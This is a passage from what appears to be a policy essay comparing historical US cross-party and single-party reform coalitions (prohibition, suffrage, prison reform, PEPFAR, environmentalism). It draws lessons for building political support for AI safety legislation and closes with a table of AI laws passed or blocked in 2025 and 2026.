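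In Ohio the League campaigned against 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature, and all of them lost. It then campaigned against the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had signed a bill letting towns vote to ban saloons, but only after persuading legislators to modify it. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. Shortly before the 1905 election, Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association urged its members to help Herrick quietly, and sent thousands of copies to churches. Herrick lost to a Democrat who favoured temperance, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won, so other politicians could see that voters had singled him out.

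The League campaigned in public only on alcohol but made private alliances on other subjects. It worked with western populists for the income tax amendment, because the federal government had relied on liquor taxes for as much as 40% of its revenue and could not easily ban alcohol without a replacement. Its allies also included suffragists, social reformers and southern racists. The Ku Klux Klan and the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, both supported prohibition without having to agree on anything else. The Klan did so out of hatred for immigrants, and the union did so because it thought employers used drink to keep workers docile.

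### The vote for prohibition, and its repeal

In 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, well short of the two-thirds that the Constitution requires. The Anti-Saloon League spent heavily on the 1916 elections, and the new Congress passed the amendment in 1917. The Senate voted 65 to 20, with Democrats 36 to 12 in favour and Republicans 29 to 8, according to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025). The House voted 282 to 128, and UPI (1917) counted 141 Democrats, 137 Republicans and four independents among the supporters. The amendment passed the House with only eight votes to spare, and neither party supplied much more than half of the 274 it needed.

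Neither party had adopted the cause, either. *Constitutional Choices* (2018), a study of the parties' part in prohibition, argues that both were split between supporters and opponents of prohibition, and that their need to manage this division led to the amendment's passage without the support of either national party. The League could recruit in both parties partly because the issue already divided them internally.

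It was also lucky in its timing. The United States had entered the First World War in April 1917, and many brewers had German names. The League presented abstinence as patriotic and beer as a German plot, and anyone who objected risked seeming disloyal. Humanities concludes that prohibition would probably have failed without the war. Thirty-six states ratified the amendment within 394 days, less than half the time the states took to ratify the Bill of Rights.

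Some supporters of the amendment then found that the Volstead Act, the law that enforced it, was more severe than they had intended. The alliance behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* could face the same problem if the declaration's principles became law.

Resistance grew in the cities, where many immigrants felt that the League's campaign had been aimed at them. *Constitutional Choices* argues that members of Congress also lost interest in prohibition, once civil service reform stopped them from using jobs in the bureau that policed the liquor trade as favours. Wheeler had controlled appointments to that bureau.

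The League endorsed the Republican Herbert Hoover in 1928. Time reported that it had never before openly chosen between presidential candidates. Earlier that year, the main group seeking repeal, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, had reorganised as a single-purpose body for members of both parties, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. It soon copied the League's tactics.

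In Pennsylvania's 1930 Republican primary for governor, the favourite, Francis Brown, was vague about prohibition. The association ran its own anti-prohibition candidate, who took 281,000 votes, mostly from Brown, and a Republican who firmly supported prohibition won by 15,000. The historian Kyvig (1979) explains in *Repealing National Prohibition* that the association had helped to nominate an opponent but thought it had taught Republicans to take a clear side on the issue. Advocates who use this tactic have to be willing to lose a race to influence later ones.

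At their 1932 conventions, the Democrats endorsed the repeal of prohibition, while the Republicans equivocated. A large women's group for repeal then backed Franklin Roosevelt. The association clearly preferred Democrats but still endorsed some Republicans for Congress, because repeal would need two-thirds majorities and 40% of the delegates at the Republican convention had favoured it. The Democrats won in a landslide, mainly because of the Depression, but politicians treated the result as a mandate to end prohibition.

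The outgoing House passed the amendment repealing Prohibition by 289 to 121 on 20 February 1933, according to Voteview's *72nd Congress > House > Vote 112*. The parties were almost equal in number, so dozens of Republicans must have voted for it. State conventions completed ratification that December.

Kyvig points out that opponents of prohibition campaigned for more than a dozen years before a major party adopted their cause, and won eighteen months later. Advocates of a one-party strategy can fairly cite this as a precedent, but it was an unusual one-party success because it followed years of cross-party campaigning and still required Republican votes. Jouett Shouse, president of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, was indignant when Roosevelt's circle claimed the credit.

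Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, even though it had passed with votes from both parties and was far harder to undo than any statute, because thirteen states could have blocked repeal of the amendment. Some of its effects continued after repeal. Nearly every state now regulated alcohol sales, and from 1936 to 1941, according to Kyvig, Americans drank about 60% as much alcohol per head as in 1915.

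### Woman suffrage and the party in power

American suffragists disagreed openly about whether to court both parties. The National American Woman Suffrage Association, the largest group, had been nonpartisan for decades. It lobbied politicians in both parties while its members campaigned for the vote state by state. Alice Paul thought this approach was too gentle. Her Congressional Union, which later became the National Woman's Party, blamed the Democrats for the lack of progress because they held the presidency and Congress.

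In 1914 Paul planned to send two organisers to every state where women could already vote, to urge women there to oppose all Democratic candidates, including those who supported suffrage, according to the University of Washington. Daily Suffragist's *Holding the party in power responsible* explains the reasoning that sparing sympathisers would have made their colleagues resent them and reduced the pressure on the party as a whole. In practice her group concentrated on a few districts where it might tip the result.

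Unlike the Anti-Saloon League, which had punished individual politicians for their votes, Paul punished a whole party for its leaders' decisions. Her method makes sense if the leaders decide what reaches the floor and care about losing seats. But it gives Democrats who support suffrage no electoral reward, and a constitutional amendment needs votes from both parties. In *Where Women Disagree*, Hackett (1915) judged that the 1914 campaign had caused "immense irritation" among women voters loyal to a party without clearly defeating any candidates. Paul's supporters said that Democrats in Washington had become more amenable, and pointed out that President Woodrow Wilson had since voted for suffrage in his own state. According to Hackett, it was much disputed whether the campaign was the reason.

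Paul's group tried again in 1916. At its June convention, Maud Younger argued that organised women could hold the balance of power and might decide the presidency, as Ms. Magazine's *Today in Feminist History* recounts. In August the party resolved to oppose every Democrat running for Congress, according to the timeline in *Photographs from the Records of the National Woman's Party*. Wilson still carried ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president. Most of those women evidently did not put suffrage first, perhaps because they already had the vote.

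From 1917, members of the National Woman's Party picketed the White House, and some were jailed and went on hunger strike. The larger association supported the war effort, kept lobbying Wilson and won a referendum in New York, which made that state's large congressional delegation answerable to women voters. Wilson endorsed the amendment on 9 January 1918. The House passed it the next day with exactly two-thirds of the vote, 272 to 136 according to Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 69*. Republicans backed it by about five to one, while Democrats split almost evenly.

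The Senate rejected the women's suffrage amendment twice, by two votes and then by one. In the 1918 elections the National American Woman Suffrage Association gave up its gentle approach and campaigned against four senators, two of whom lost, a Republican and a Democrat. Republicans also took control of Congress that year. The new House passed the amendment by more than three to one, and the Senate followed in June 1919 by 56 to 25. The states completed ratification in August 1920.

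Each group claimed credit for the victory. The association's members thought patient nonpartisan work and women's war service had won Wilson over. Paul's followers thought Wilson had acted because they had threatened his party and embarrassed him, and they accused their rivals of abandoning suffrage during the war. Both groups were pressing Wilson in the same months, so his change of mind cannot show which of them caused it. They may also have helped each other, since politicians could deal with the moderate association to get rid of the pickets.

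The elections are more informative. Paul's 1916 campaign clearly failed to turn women voters against Wilson. In 1918 the association targeted four candidates and two lost, at a time when suffrage had been only one or two votes short in the Senate. This is some evidence for the League's method of punishing individuals rather than a whole party, but Republicans also gained seats across the country that year for reasons unrelated to suffrage.

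The suffrage and prohibition amendments both passed with votes from both parties, so bipartisan support cannot explain why suffrage proved far more secure. A more likely reason is that suffrage created millions of voters with an interest in keeping it, while prohibition gave millions of drinkers a reason to repeal it. An audit requirement for AI companies would not create a similarly large group of voters for or against it, but it would give the audited companies a reason to lobby against it.

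### Prison reform and the conservative messenger

The League threatened politicians with defeat, but prison reformers in the 2000s had few voters behind them and depended on persuading conservatives that they could support reform and remain conservative. David Dagan and Steven Teles describe their campaign in *Prison Break* (2016). Since the 1970s, Republicans had won elections by promising harsher sentences, and many Democrats had joined them for fear of looking weak. More evidence that prisons were expensive or ineffective did little to change this as long as it came from liberals.

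Dagan and Teles argue that people judge an unfamiliar position partly by whether somebody like them holds it. In what they call "identity vouching", a person whose loyalty the group doesn't doubt assures the others that a position is safe. Chuck Colson and Pat Nolan, for example, could not easily be mistaken for liberals, and both had been in prison. Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, was imprisoned over the Watergate scandal and later founded an evangelical ministry to prisoners. Nolan had led the Republicans in California's lower house before he was convicted of corruption.

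Prison reformers began with issues that carried little political risk for conservatives. Congress passed a law against prison rape without opposition in 2003, and later funded help for people leaving prison. In 2007 two Texas legislators, Republican Jerry Madden and Democrat John Whitmire, persuaded their state to spend $241 million on treatment and alternatives to prison instead of building the prisons that officials had forecast it would need. A conservative think tank in Texas then launched a campaign called Right on Crime, which Newt Gingrich and Ronald Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, endorsed. Other Republicans could now cite the example of Texas, which had a reputation for being tough on crime.

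Among conservatives, libertarians disliked government power, evangelicals believed in redemption, and budget-cutters resented the cost of prisons, so each group could support shorter sentences on its own principles. Reformers didn't ask them to compromise with liberals. Supporters of a wide alliance on AI want something similar from Bannon and Sanders. In prison reform, however, liberals often left the public argument to conservatives, which would be hard to do at an assembly where everyone shares a stage.

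Even with friendly messengers, reformers had to make concessions. In 2015 senators from both parties proposed a bill to shorten many mandatory sentences, but the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, never brought it to the floor. In May 2018 the House voted 360 to 59 for a narrower bill that covered conditions and rehabilitation in federal prisons but not sentencing. Nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats who thought it did too little.

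The Senate put some sentencing changes back. The mandatory term for certain repeat drug offenders fell from life to 25 years, for example, and prisoners serving long sentences under an old crack cocaine law could ask for shorter ones. To win more Republicans, the sponsors lengthened the list of crimes that disqualified prisoners from earning earlier release, and most of the new sentencing rules did not apply to people already serving their terms. Trump endorsed the revised bill after his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, lobbied for it. The First Step Act passed the Senate by 87 to 12 and the House by 358 to 36 in December 2018, with only Republicans opposed.

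The First Step Act applies to federal prisons, which hold roughly one in eight American prisoners, not counting those in local jails. Further reform has been harder to pass. In 2021 the House voted 361 to 66 to end the remaining difference between sentences for crack and powder cocaine, but the Senate never voted on the bill. By 2023 DeSantis, who had voted for the House's version of the First Step Act in 2018, was calling it a "jailbreak bill". A conservative's support can make a reform acceptable to other conservatives for a time, but a rival who wants to look tougher can still turn against it.

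### AIDS relief and the return of abortion

In January 2003 George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on AIDS in poor countries, through a programme that became known as PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Health activists and members of the Congressional Black Caucus had been demanding affordable treatment for Africans for years. Evangelicals came to the cause through missionaries and charity workers who had watched people die. Franklin Graham, a preacher who ran one of those charities, helped change the mind of Senator Jesse Helms, long one of the fiercest opponents of spending on AIDS. The singer Bono also lobbied Helms.

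Activists saw treatment as a right, evangelicals saw it as a Christian duty, and the two groups disagreed sharply about sex. The 2003 law therefore gave each something. It paid for drugs on a scale that activists had hardly hoped for. It also reserved a third of its prevention money for programmes that promoted abstinence until marriage, and let religious organisations decline to provide things they objected to, such as condoms. Many health experts thought the abstinence rule wasteful, but most of the programme's supporters accepted it in exchange for the treatment money. The House passed the bill by 375 to 41.

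Congress renewed PEPFAR in 2008 by 303 to 115 in the House and 80 to 16 in the Senate. The renewal authorised up to $48 billion for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and replaced the fixed share of funding for abstinence with a looser requirement. Congress renewed the programme again in 2013 and 2018 with almost no dispute. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

The alliance had lasted two decades by keeping abortion out of the program. American law already barred foreign aid from paying for abortions. In 2023, a year after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the New Jersey Republican Chris Smith accused the Biden administration of using PEPFAR to promote abortion through partner organisations. Smith had sponsored the 2018 renewal, so his colleagues could not dismiss him as a habitual opponent. Anti-abortion groups warned Republicans that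 they would hold a vote for a simple five-year renewal against them. Republicans wanted to deny funds to foreign groups that used money from other sources to provide or promote abortion, and Democrats refused.

Parts of PEPFAR's legal authority expired in September 2023. Congress kept funding the programme, and in March 2024 it extended those provisions for only one year, after which they lapsed again. People other than PEPFAR's supporters had attached a second cause to the programme, and a single-issue group has no sure way to prevent this. An AI bill could suffer in the same way if, for example, a dispute over political bias in chatbots spread to the agency that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

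President Trump did greater damage. In January 2025 he froze foreign aid, including PEPFAR. His administration soon issued a waiver for life-saving treatment, but many clinics had already stopped work. The administration then dismantled the aid agency that delivered much of the programme. When the White House asked Congress that summer to cancel $400 million of PEPFAR's money, Republican senators insisted on removing the cut. In September 2025 the State Department announced a plan to hand more of the work and cost to the recipient countries' governments. Support in both parties protected some of the budget but did not stop the president from halting the work, and an AI law would face the same risk.

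### Why remembered successes can mislead

People looking for examples of cross-party coalitions tend to pick causes that succeeded. Some of those causes may have been easier from the start, and an easy cause is more likely both to attract supporters in two parties and to become law. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because the choice of cases distorts what they appear to show.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 60% of 20 easy causes and 10% of 80 hard ones succeed, whether or not they have cross-party coalitions. If 15 of the easy causes and 20 of the hard ones form such coalitions, 11 of those 35 causes will succeed, or 31%. Of the 65 causes without coalitions, 9 will succeed, or 14%. Coalitions would seem to more than double a cause's chance of success, even though they have no effect.

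Each of the four causes had advantages of this kind. Falling crime made shorter sentences easier to defend, and no large American industry stood to lose from treating AIDS in Africa. Broadstreet's *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation* notes that prohibition was easy for voters to understand and did not line up neatly with party. It expresses doubt that its findings about how well legislators represented their voters on alcohol would hold for more complex issues, and rules for frontier AI models are more complex. But prohibition abolished the country's fifth-largest industry, so a wealthy opponent does not always prevent a cross-party victory.

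Even a broad coalition can fail to get a bill through Congress. In 2013 business groups, unions, Catholic bishops and many evangelicals supported an immigration bill that senators from both parties had written. That coalition was about as broad as any the AI safety movement could hope to build. The bill passed the Senate 68 to 32, but the House never voted on it because Republican leaders would not bring up a bill that most of their members opposed.

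Comparing groups that worked on the same cause avoids part of the problem, because the cause was equally hard for all of them. The Prohibition Party and the Anti-Saloon League wanted the same ban on alcohol. The party had run candidates since 1872 and never came close to governing, while the League got its amendment through Congress 24 years after it began. The League benefited from the party's earlier campaigning, the new income tax and a war with Germany. Even so, the comparison is better evidence for working within both parties than the size of any final vote, and it favours a group that could unseat politicians of either party.

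## Causes that joined one party

The Anti-Saloon League stayed independent of both parties so that it could threaten either. Unions in the 1930s and conservative Christians in the 1970s each allied with one party instead, and both alliances have lasted. The environmental movement shifted towards the Democrats more gradually, losing nearly all its Republican support in Congress.

### What unions and the Christian Right brought to their parties

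The political scientist Daniel Schlozman calls such movements "anchors", because they become a fixed part of a party's coalition and shape its programme for decades. In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), he describes the alliance as a bargain in which the movement supplies votes, money and volunteer networks in exchange for policy and a say in the party's direction. Party leaders accept only if they think the movement will help them win a majority without driving away too many of their existing supporters. According to The Nation's *How to Take Over a Political Party*, the book's readers include activists such as Justice Democrats, who want to change the Democratic Party from within.

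By 1936, unions could offer the Democrats votes and money. The CIO, a new federation of industrial unions, was signing up workers in states that could decide a presidential election, and the miners' union alone put nearly $500,000 into Franklin Roosevelt's campaign. The year before, a Democratic Congress had passed the Wagner Act, which obliged employers to bargain with the union their workers chose. A federal minimum wage followed in 1938. In return, most union leaders gave up the idea of a separate labour party. By 1950 the CIO had expelled 11 member unions as Communist-led, which made it an easier partner for Democrats.

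The Christian Right's main asset was its churches. After the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell founded the Moral Majority in 1979, pastors registered voters who had often stayed out of politics, and in the 1990s the Christian Coalition handed out millions of voter guides. Republicans rewarded the movement largely by appointing conservative judges. The Supreme Court did not end the constitutional right to abortion until 2022, 42 years after Ronald Reagan first won the presidency with evangelical support.

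Neither the labour movement nor the anti-abortion movement could count on its party's votes. In 1947 Congress overrode Harry Truman's veto of the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricted strikes and union contracts, with House Democrats voting 106 to 71 against him. In 1978 Democrats held the presidency and about 60 Senate seats, but a bill to make it easier to organise unions died two votes short of ending a filibuster. Reagan's first Supreme Court nominee was Sandra Day O'Connor, whom anti-abortion groups opposed and who later voted to uphold the right to abortion. In 2024 the Republican platform dropped its long-standing call for national limits on abortion. Each movement could complain, but it could hardly help the other party win, so its own party risked little by disappointing it.

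### Movements that parties turned away

In 1896 the Democrats adopted the farmers' demand for silver coinage and nominated William Jennings Bryan, but they ignored most of the rest of the Populist programme. The Populists endorsed Bryan anyway. He lost, and their party soon collapsed.

Opponents of the Vietnam War could draw large crowds to protests, but they had no organisation that could promise Democrats a bloc of votes, and many distrusted elections. They helped George McGovern win the Democratic nomination in 1972, but he lost 49 states, which seemed to prove that the movement drove voters away. Abolitionists achieved more after they joined the new Republican Party in the 1850s, helping to win constitutional amendments that ended slavery and promised equal rights. They lost their influence in the 1870s, when Republican leaders decided that defending Black southerners no longer won elections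 in the North.

By Schlozman's test, it is doubtful that the AI safety movement could anchor a party. It has rich donors but nothing like union halls or congregations. Democrats can also attract voters who dislike the AI industry without adopting the movement's fear of catastrophe, much as earlier Democrats adopted the Populists' demand for silver coinage but not the rest of their program.

Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* contrasts Schlozman with Frances Fox Piven, who thinks movements win by causing disruption from outside until politicians have to respond. That strategy may suit a movement with few votes to trade, but it lets politicians decide how to respond.

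### How environmentalists lost the Republicans

In 1970 the House passed the Clean Air Act with one vote against, and the Senate passed it with none. Two years later Congress overrode Richard Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act by 247 to 23 in the House and 52 to 12 in the Senate, with many Republican votes. Nixon had proposed the Environmental Protection Agency himself, so he was not opposed to environmental protection.

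The last major cross-party success came in 1990 under another Republican president, George H. W. Bush. Congress amended the Clean Air Act by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. To halve acid rain, the amendments capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let companies trade permits under the cap. *The Sordid History of Congressional Acceptance and Rejection of Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) calls the programme a great success for Congress. Emissions eventually fell much further than officials had projected, and at a lower cost.

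The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress since 1970 on how often they vote its way. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, averaged each party's House and Senate scores to measure the gap between the parties. The table gives her figures up to 2010. The 2017 figure is calculated with her method from the party averages in Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F’s on Their Environmental Report Card* (2018).

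| Year | Democrats' average score minus Republicans' average score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |
| 2017 | 90.5 |

The average environmental rating of congressional Republicans last exceeded 30% in 1990. In 2017 it was 5% in the House and 1% in the Senate, while Democrats averaged 94% and 93%. Even House Republicans who had joined the bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus averaged 16%, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. Joining a caucus is much easier for a politician than voting against the party, so membership in the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may also be weak evidence of how a member will vote.

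The scores somewhat exaggerate the split, because the League of Conservation Voters picks the votes and normally leaves out environmental measures that nearly everyone supports. It has also begun to count votes on other subjects. Its *2025 Scorecard Report* includes the House vote on a voter registration bill, so a Republican who backed that bill would have lost points regardless of their environmental record. *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (Cama, 2026) reported that 118 Democrats got 100% on the same scorecard. But selective scoring alone could not have widened the gap from 29 points to 90.

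### Rival explanations for the split

Geography does not seem to have been the main cause of the parties' split on the environment, although Republicans did gain the South and much of the oil country from Democrats. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, looked at states that had one senator from each party. Both senators answered to the same voters, so if geography were the main cause, their environmental voting scores should have stayed fairly close. Instead, they moved apart about as far as the parties did in the whole Senate. In the early 1970s, a legislator's age, education and home district all helped to predict their environmental votes. By 2015, party far outweighed nearly every other predictor.

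Donors are a better explanation, because they can press two senators from one state in different directions. In 1990 Republicans received 62% of the oil and gas industry's campaign money and 59% of the coal industry's, while banks split theirs almost evenly. Both energy industries then came to give overwhelmingly to Republicans. Karol warns that donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, so the money could have followed the votes. The records also begin only in 1990, when the parties were already some way apart.

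Conservative think tanks, some with money from energy companies, attacked the science as well as the regulations. Skocpol cites a study of 141 books sceptical of environmentalism published between 1972 and 2005, of which 130 had ties to such think tanks. The number of books rose sharply in the 1990s, just as Republican scores fell. She treats the books as a sign of a wider campaign that gave politicians a respectable reason to vote no.

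Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause only in February 2007, after a United Nations panel had published a major climate report, and doubts rose fastest among Republican voters. Most of the divergence in Congress had already happened by then, so the network's coverage cannot explain why Republican politicians left the cause, though it may explain why they found it hard to come back.

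Environmental groups also took sides in presidential elections. In 1976 the League of Conservation Voters called the Democrat Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and President Gerald Ford "hopeless", but did not endorse Carter. It endorsed him in 1980 and has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since, as the Sierra Club has since 1984. These endorsements began before the gap opened, so they could have helped to cause it. But the groups had good reason to endorse Democrats, because Reagan had allied himself with western opponents of federal land protection.

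Once inside the Democratic coalition, environmental groups took on its other causes. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol 2019) describes how they embraced immigration reform, sided with unions on trade and joined civil rights groups in fights over judges. The "second cause" essay warns AI safety advocates against taking on other causes in this way. But a movement inside a party does so less from a lack of discipline than because allies who help with a clean air bill expect help in return.

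Each of these causes probably contributed, and they reinforced one another. According to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, more than 70% of both Democratic and Republican voters in 1990 wanted the government to spend more on the environment. The order of what followed matters most for AI: Republican politicians withdrew their support first, and their voters followed over the next 20 years. Ganapathy's "80-20 issue" could become partisan in the same way.

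### Why the climate bill failed and the health bill passed

Supporters of climate legislation tried to repeat the success of 1990. In 2007 large companies and environmental groups formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership to draft a bill that would cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Its members assumed that business support would bring Republican votes. They especially hoped for support from John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills in 2003 and 2005.

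In June 2009 the House passed a version of the plan by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against. Most of those Democrats came from places that depended on coal or oil. Senate Democrats from similar states were also unwilling to vote for it, so the bill needed Republican senators. Rahm Emanuel, the White House chief of staff, told its advocates to "get me some Republicans", but they found none. McCain had already moved right to win his party's presidential nomination. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on the bill.

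Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the one for the Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed in March 2010 without any Republican votes. Health reformers had built a nationwide network of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, with a budget of about $47 million. The network demanded a government-run insurance option, failed to get it, and kept pressing wavering Democrats to pass the rest. The climate campaign spent more, mostly on negotiations in Washington and vague advertisements about green jobs. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

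The partnership also constrained the companies less than the environmental groups. A company could help draft the bill while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they repeatedly made concessions to keep the companies in the negotiations. Safety groups that negotiate an AI bill with frontier developers could end up in the same position, since a developer can endorse audits and still fund lobbying against them.

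Skocpol concludes that reformers need organised support outside Washington, which favours a wide alliance over quiet bargaining between elites. Her comparison doesn't fully establish this, because health reform had all 60 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus within reach and the climate bill never did. A climate network as good as the one for health reform might still have failed. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) adds that bills in Congress usually fail, so the climate bill's failure needs no special explanation. Skocpol objected to headlines that blamed environmentalists, and replied in Grist's *Learning from the Cap and Trade Debate* that the problem she had named was Republican extremism.

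### Heninger's lessons for AI safety

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, puts more weight on the activists' decisions. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship* he argues that climate scientists and environmentalists courted Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Several flawed bills in the 1990s then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with those Republicans. He thinks other choices could have kept the issue bipartisan. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* notes that the partisan split is wider in the United States than in other countries.

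He also argues that partisanship made the movement less effective. By his count, Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Executive policy began to swing with each election. Barack Obama's administration negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025.

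The count of laws is weaker evidence than it looks, and much weaker than the swings in executive policy. Congress needed fewer new laws once it had passed the main statutes, and a count gives a minor amendment the same weight as a law that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. Some cross-party successes also came after the split. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty amendment phasing down certain refrigerant gases, with the support of American chemical manufacturers.

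Heninger compares AI safety today to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had yet to form a firm opinion. His advice to its advocates is to:

- build alliances with people and institutions in both parties, including people culturally unlike those now in the field;
- keep courting a party after it starts to turn hostile;
- avoid proposing flawed bills that opponents can rally against;
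- stay off subjects outside the core issue;
- look for local issues, where unusual partnerships are easier;
- separate claims about facts from claims about what ought to happen.

Some of this advice conflicts, because unions and other new allies may expect support on their own issues. Heninger warns against learning too much from a single movement. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written in the style of an academic referee report, found "critical flaws" in his study and would have rejected it.

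The main doubt is whether better outreach could have kept Republicans' support for environmental policy. Karol's account suggests that environmental rules threatened industries close to the party, so Republican politicians would have faced pressure to withdraw their support however well activists treated them. But that pressure already existed in 1990, when most Republicans voted for the acid rain programme, so outreach might at least have slowed the break. Heninger's advice is easier to follow while neither party has settled its view of AI.

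### Two party-line laws and what became of them

A law that one party passes alone can last. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed alone, survived 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers and had promised repeal for seven years. The House passed a repeal bill in May, but in July the Senate rejected a reduced version by 51 to 49, when McCain and two other Republicans joined the Democrats.

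The climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act did worse. Democrats passed the law in August 2022, again without a Republican vote. It was then expected to provide about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly in tax credits. In July 2025 Republicans ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels and set early deadlines for wind and solar farms. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and large batteries remain available well into the 2030s, so the League of Conservation Voters' claim that Republicans "gutted" the climate provisions is too strong. But the parts that most households could use were gone within three and a half years.

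Neither law received any votes from the minority party, so that cannot explain why one fared better. A more likely reason is who stood to lose from repeal. By 2017 about 20 million people had gained health insurance, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the Senate's reduced repeal bill to leave some 16 million more people uninsured within a decade. Hospitals also depended on the health law's funding, as did the 31 states that had expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer people. Several of those states had Republican governors. Patients and governors could describe exactly what they would lose.

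People who might have bought an electric car in 2027 are unlikely to call a senator about losing a discount they hadn't yet received. Companies building battery factories, many of them in Republican districts, had more at stake. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all the energy credits. Most of those still in office voted for the 2025 law anyway. The law kept many of the manufacturing credits and let wind and solar projects that started early enough keep theirs, so some of the firms best placed to resist it had less reason to.

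The 2025 cuts were also part of a much larger bill that extended Trump's tax cuts, so a Republican who wanted to save the energy credits had to vote against lower taxes, whereas the Senate in 2017 was voting only on health care.

Luck mattered as well. Three Republican senators voted no both times. In 2017 the party had 52 seats, so three defections left it with 49 votes. In 2025 it had 53, which left 50, and Vice-President Vance broke the tie. The extra seat may not fully explain the different outcomes, because party leaders bargain until they have just enough votes, but the health law came very close to losing its main provisions.

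What happened to the separate parts of the health law supports the idea that beneficiaries matter. The insurance subsidies and the ban on refusing sick customers survived the 2017 attempt to repeal the law. Later that year Republicans removed the penalty for going without insurance. The penalty had cost people money and given them no visible benefit. In 2019 large majorities of both parties repealed a tax on expensive health plans before anyone had paid it. But the 2025 law cut Medicaid, and at the end of that year Congress let some extra insurance subsidies expire, so even benefits are vulnerable.

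An audit requirement for frontier developers resembles the insurance penalty more than the subsidies, since the public would benefit only from accidents that didn't happen. Supporters of a one-party AI law could try to give it visible beneficiaries, for example by letting parents sue over harm from chatbots. That would make the right to sue harder to repeal, but a later Congress could keep that right and drop the audits.

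These cases give the one-party strategy some support. A party can pass very large laws in a short time, and in 2010 and 2022 Democrats did so without a single Republican vote. But between 1995 and 2026 they held the presidency and both chambers for only four years, and after their bill failed in 2010, climate advocates waited 12 years for a law. Obama's re-election in 2012 also protected the health law until millions of people were using its main benefits, which didn't begin until 2014. The climate law had no such protection. A Democratic AI law passed in 2029 would similarly depend on the 2032 election.

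## What AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026, and with whose votes

By the end of 2026, American legislators had voted on AI often enough to show which alliances could get results. The table lists the measures that show this most clearly, and counts independents who caucus with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Measure | Date | What it does | Who controlled the government | Votes by party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
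| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Signed 19 May 2025 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | Republicans | House: Republicans 207–2, Democrats 202–0. Senate: unanimous | Law |
| Amendment on state AI rules (federal) | 1 July 2025 | Removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill | Republicans | Senate: Republicans 52–1, Democrats 47–0 | Moratorium removed |
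| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Democrats | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7; Democrats could pass it alone | Law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Sets similar duties for frontier developers | Democrats | Democrats could pass it alone; some Republicans joined them | Law, in force from January 2027 |
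| AI Emergency Button Act (federal) | 16 September 2026 | Would make developers install a means of shutting models down | Republicans | No recorded vote; one Republican objected | Blocked |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that the parties can still pass a law about AI with almost no dissent. Ted Cruz wrote it, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was its other leading sponsor, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Websites have 48 hours to remove an image after a victim complains. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that encryption advocates raised privacy objections. But only two House members voted no, both Republicans according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025* (2025).

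The law addressed a harm with easily identifiable victims, and the president was willing to sign it. It also requires nothing of companies that train models, so frontier developers had little reason to fight it. Sixteen months later, Cruz and Klobuchar were trying to write a law that would restrict those developers, but they could not agree on a text.

### The state laws and their Republican votes

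SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. It also requires them to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025). It does not give the state power to halt a model.

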